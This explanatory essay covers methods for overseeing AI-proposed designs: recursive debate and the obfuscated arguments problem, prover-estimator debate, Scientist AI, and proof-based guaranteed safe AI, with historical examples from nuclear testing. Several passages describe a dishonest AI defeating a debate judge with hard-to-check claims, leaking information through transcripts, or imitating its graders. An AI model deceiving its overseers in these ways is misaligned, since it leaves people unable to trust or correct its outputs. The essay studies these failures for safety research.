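In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. In the recursive version, one system splits its claim into smaller ones, its opponent picks one to dispute, and the first system splits that one. This repeats until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check. If each claim splits into ten and this happens six times, the full argument has a million small claims, but the judge checks only one.

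The method works if the honest opponent can find the false claim. In 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest system could prevent this, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. The system answers an easy question with an argument made of claims that are hard to check. The opponent knows that the conclusion is false, so at least one claim must be false, but it can't tell which. If one claim in 100 is false, the opponent's guess will be right only 1% of the time. The judge can't reject every argument that is too hard to check, because that would rule out many good ones.

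In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one system, the prover, splits the problem into claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The prover then picks one probability and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

The estimator therefore does not have to find the false claim. In a simplified case, it could give each of the 100 claims a 99% probability of being true. That implies one expected error, which is enough to stop the argument from establishing its conclusion. The prover would have to show that one particular estimate is wrong. Arguing that the false claim deserves less than 99% would expose the flaw in its own argument, and arguing that a true claim deserves 100% would gain it only one percentage point.

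The best result so far is a theorem showing that an honest system can win with about as much computing power as its dishonest opponent, provided the argument is stable. Stability roughly means that small changes in the probabilities do not overturn the argument's conclusion. An honest estimator can defeat a false argument without stability, but an honest prover needs stability to get a true conclusion accepted. The method may therefore be more likely to reject good designs than to accept bad ones.

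This condition is strict for designs. An explanation in which each of 100 steps must hold is unstable, because a 1% doubt about each step is enough to undermine it. An explanation with several separate lines of evidence for the same conclusion is much more likely to survive. A system that has to defend the particle in a debate of this kind would therefore do better to offer the ozone chemistry, the Pinatubo records and a physical limit on the possible change in rainfall, rather than one long causal chain.

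The theorem does not guarantee that real systems will behave honestly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that linking success in debate to honesty takes further assumptions about training and use, and that debaters who stay honest and follow the rules can still pass on information they shouldn't through the transcript. The judge must also be able to settle the smallest claims. If the debate about the particle comes down to how much rain will fall over India in the tenth year, no judge can look up the answer.

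### Scientist AI

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building a Scientist AI, a system without goals of its own in the world. One part would suggest theories that explain the available observations, and another would use those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. The system would explain what people write rather than imitate it. If a thousand articles claim that a drug is safe, it should assess whether the drug's safety or its manufacturer's advertising better explains those claims.

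Keeping several theories matters most for rare disasters. Suppose the system gives a 60% chance to a theory on which the particle has a 0.1% risk of ruining harvests, a 30% chance to one on which the risk is 1%, and a 10% chance to one on which it is 50%. The most probable theory alone suggests a risk of 0.1%. Averaging over all three gives

0.6 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.054

or about 5.4%. A more cautious rule would use the worst figure from any theory that is still plausible, which is 50%. In 2024 Bengio and other colleagues proved that rules of this kind can limit the risk of harm even when nobody knows which theory is right. The proof assumes that the right theory is among those the system considers and that the system does not start by ruling it out.

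That assumption would have failed for refrigerators in 1930, when nobody had considered that they might lead to the destruction of ozone. A capable system might have thought of it, which is one reason to want one. But the 2025 paper only proposes such a system, and Friedl and colleagues say that their results apply to systems like it. If training only rewards answers that people mark as correct, even a system without goals can learn to imitate the people marking them. Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid this by training the system to find good explanations of the data. Whether its answers are honest would then depend on the honest theory explaining the data better than a theory about what people believe, and the two may fit equally well wherever people have never been wrong.

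### Proofs against a world model

People can rely on a computer-checked proof without trusting its author. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed using such proofs for AI systems, an approach they called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the world responds to actions; a specification, which states what must not happen; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the design meets the specification in that world model.

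For example, suppose a water tank holds 100 litres, and the specification is that it must not overflow. In the world model, water flows in at no more than 2 litres a minute and the valve takes 3 minutes to close. If the controller starts to close the valve at 90 litres, at most 6 more litres can enter, so the level never passes 96. This proof is correct, but the tank can still overflow if rain also falls into it.

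Proofs have worked best so far for software, where people created the system that the proof describes. CompCert is a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) with a proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the code. When researchers tested compilers with random programs around 2010, they found hundreds of bugs in ordinary ones, but only a few in CompCert, all in parts that its proof did not cover. This is very good evidence that proofs work within their limits, but a proof can still miss problems outside its assumptions. In 2018 researchers revealed that most modern processors can leak secrets when they guess which instructions come next and run them early. A proof cannot rule this out if it assumes that processors behave as their manuals describe.

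No world model of the atmosphere, let alone of human society, is as reliable as a processor's manual. Writing the specification can also be as hard as producing the design. Wentworth imagines an AI system that proves a certain refrigerator is the best one for him given his long-term values. He could check the proof's logic but not its assumptions about his values, because he doesn't understand his values well enough. Similarly, "the particle must not harm anyone" is harder to specify than "the tank must not overflow."

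The plan therefore requires a mechanistic model of the world around the design instead of an explanation of the design itself. This is progress because the same model can serve many designs, and people can test its predictions against past events. If an AI system writes the model, however, somebody has to check that it hasn't left out something important, such as rain.

### Where the demand is strongest

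The case for requiring a mechanism is strongest for a design like the particle, because there is so little else to rely on, but the requirement is also hardest to enforce there. If one in ten such designs is disastrous and people will accept a risk of only one in a thousand, their checks need a likelihood ratio of about 111. The ratio for readers of ChatGPT's explanations was about 1.3.

People have sometimes met a standard like this. Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion could start a runaway reaction in the nitrogen of the air. No small test could settle the question. They correctly calculated that the heated air would lose energy faster than the reactions could supply it, even on assumptions that favoured a runaway. In 1954 American weapon designers expected a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll to release about as much energy as 6 million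 tonnes of TNT. It released the equivalent of 15 million tonnes, and fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The designers had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the fuel, was inert.

Both groups were experts who knew much of the physics. But in 1945 the physicists asked whether the worst case was possible at all and left a margin for error, while in 1954 the designers relied on a best estimate that omitted a reaction. For a design that cannot be tested, an explanation that shows the most harm it could do is therefore far more useful than one that describes how it should work. The explanation also has to come from people who can redo the calculation, or from a system with no reason to hide an error in it.

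When nobody can supply an explanation of that quality, people can still enforce the demand by refusing the design, as Christiano's customer refuses the doubtful program. They can ask for a particle that falls out of the sky within a year, so that they can start with a small amount and stop if the rains change. Stopping after decades of use would be dangerous, because the warming that the particles had hidden would return quickly. AI developers can similarly ask for many small pieces of safety research that they can test, and increase their systems' abilities gradually enough to learn from each stage.

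Refusing a proposal takes time, and the second step of Yudkowsky's argument is that developers may not have much. Carlsmith is more hopeful, but he also thinks developers would need to slow down deliberately even if AI systems took over much of the safety research. A developer with a competitor a few months behind may feel forced to use a proposal it cannot check, and if it refuses, the competitor may accept a similar one.
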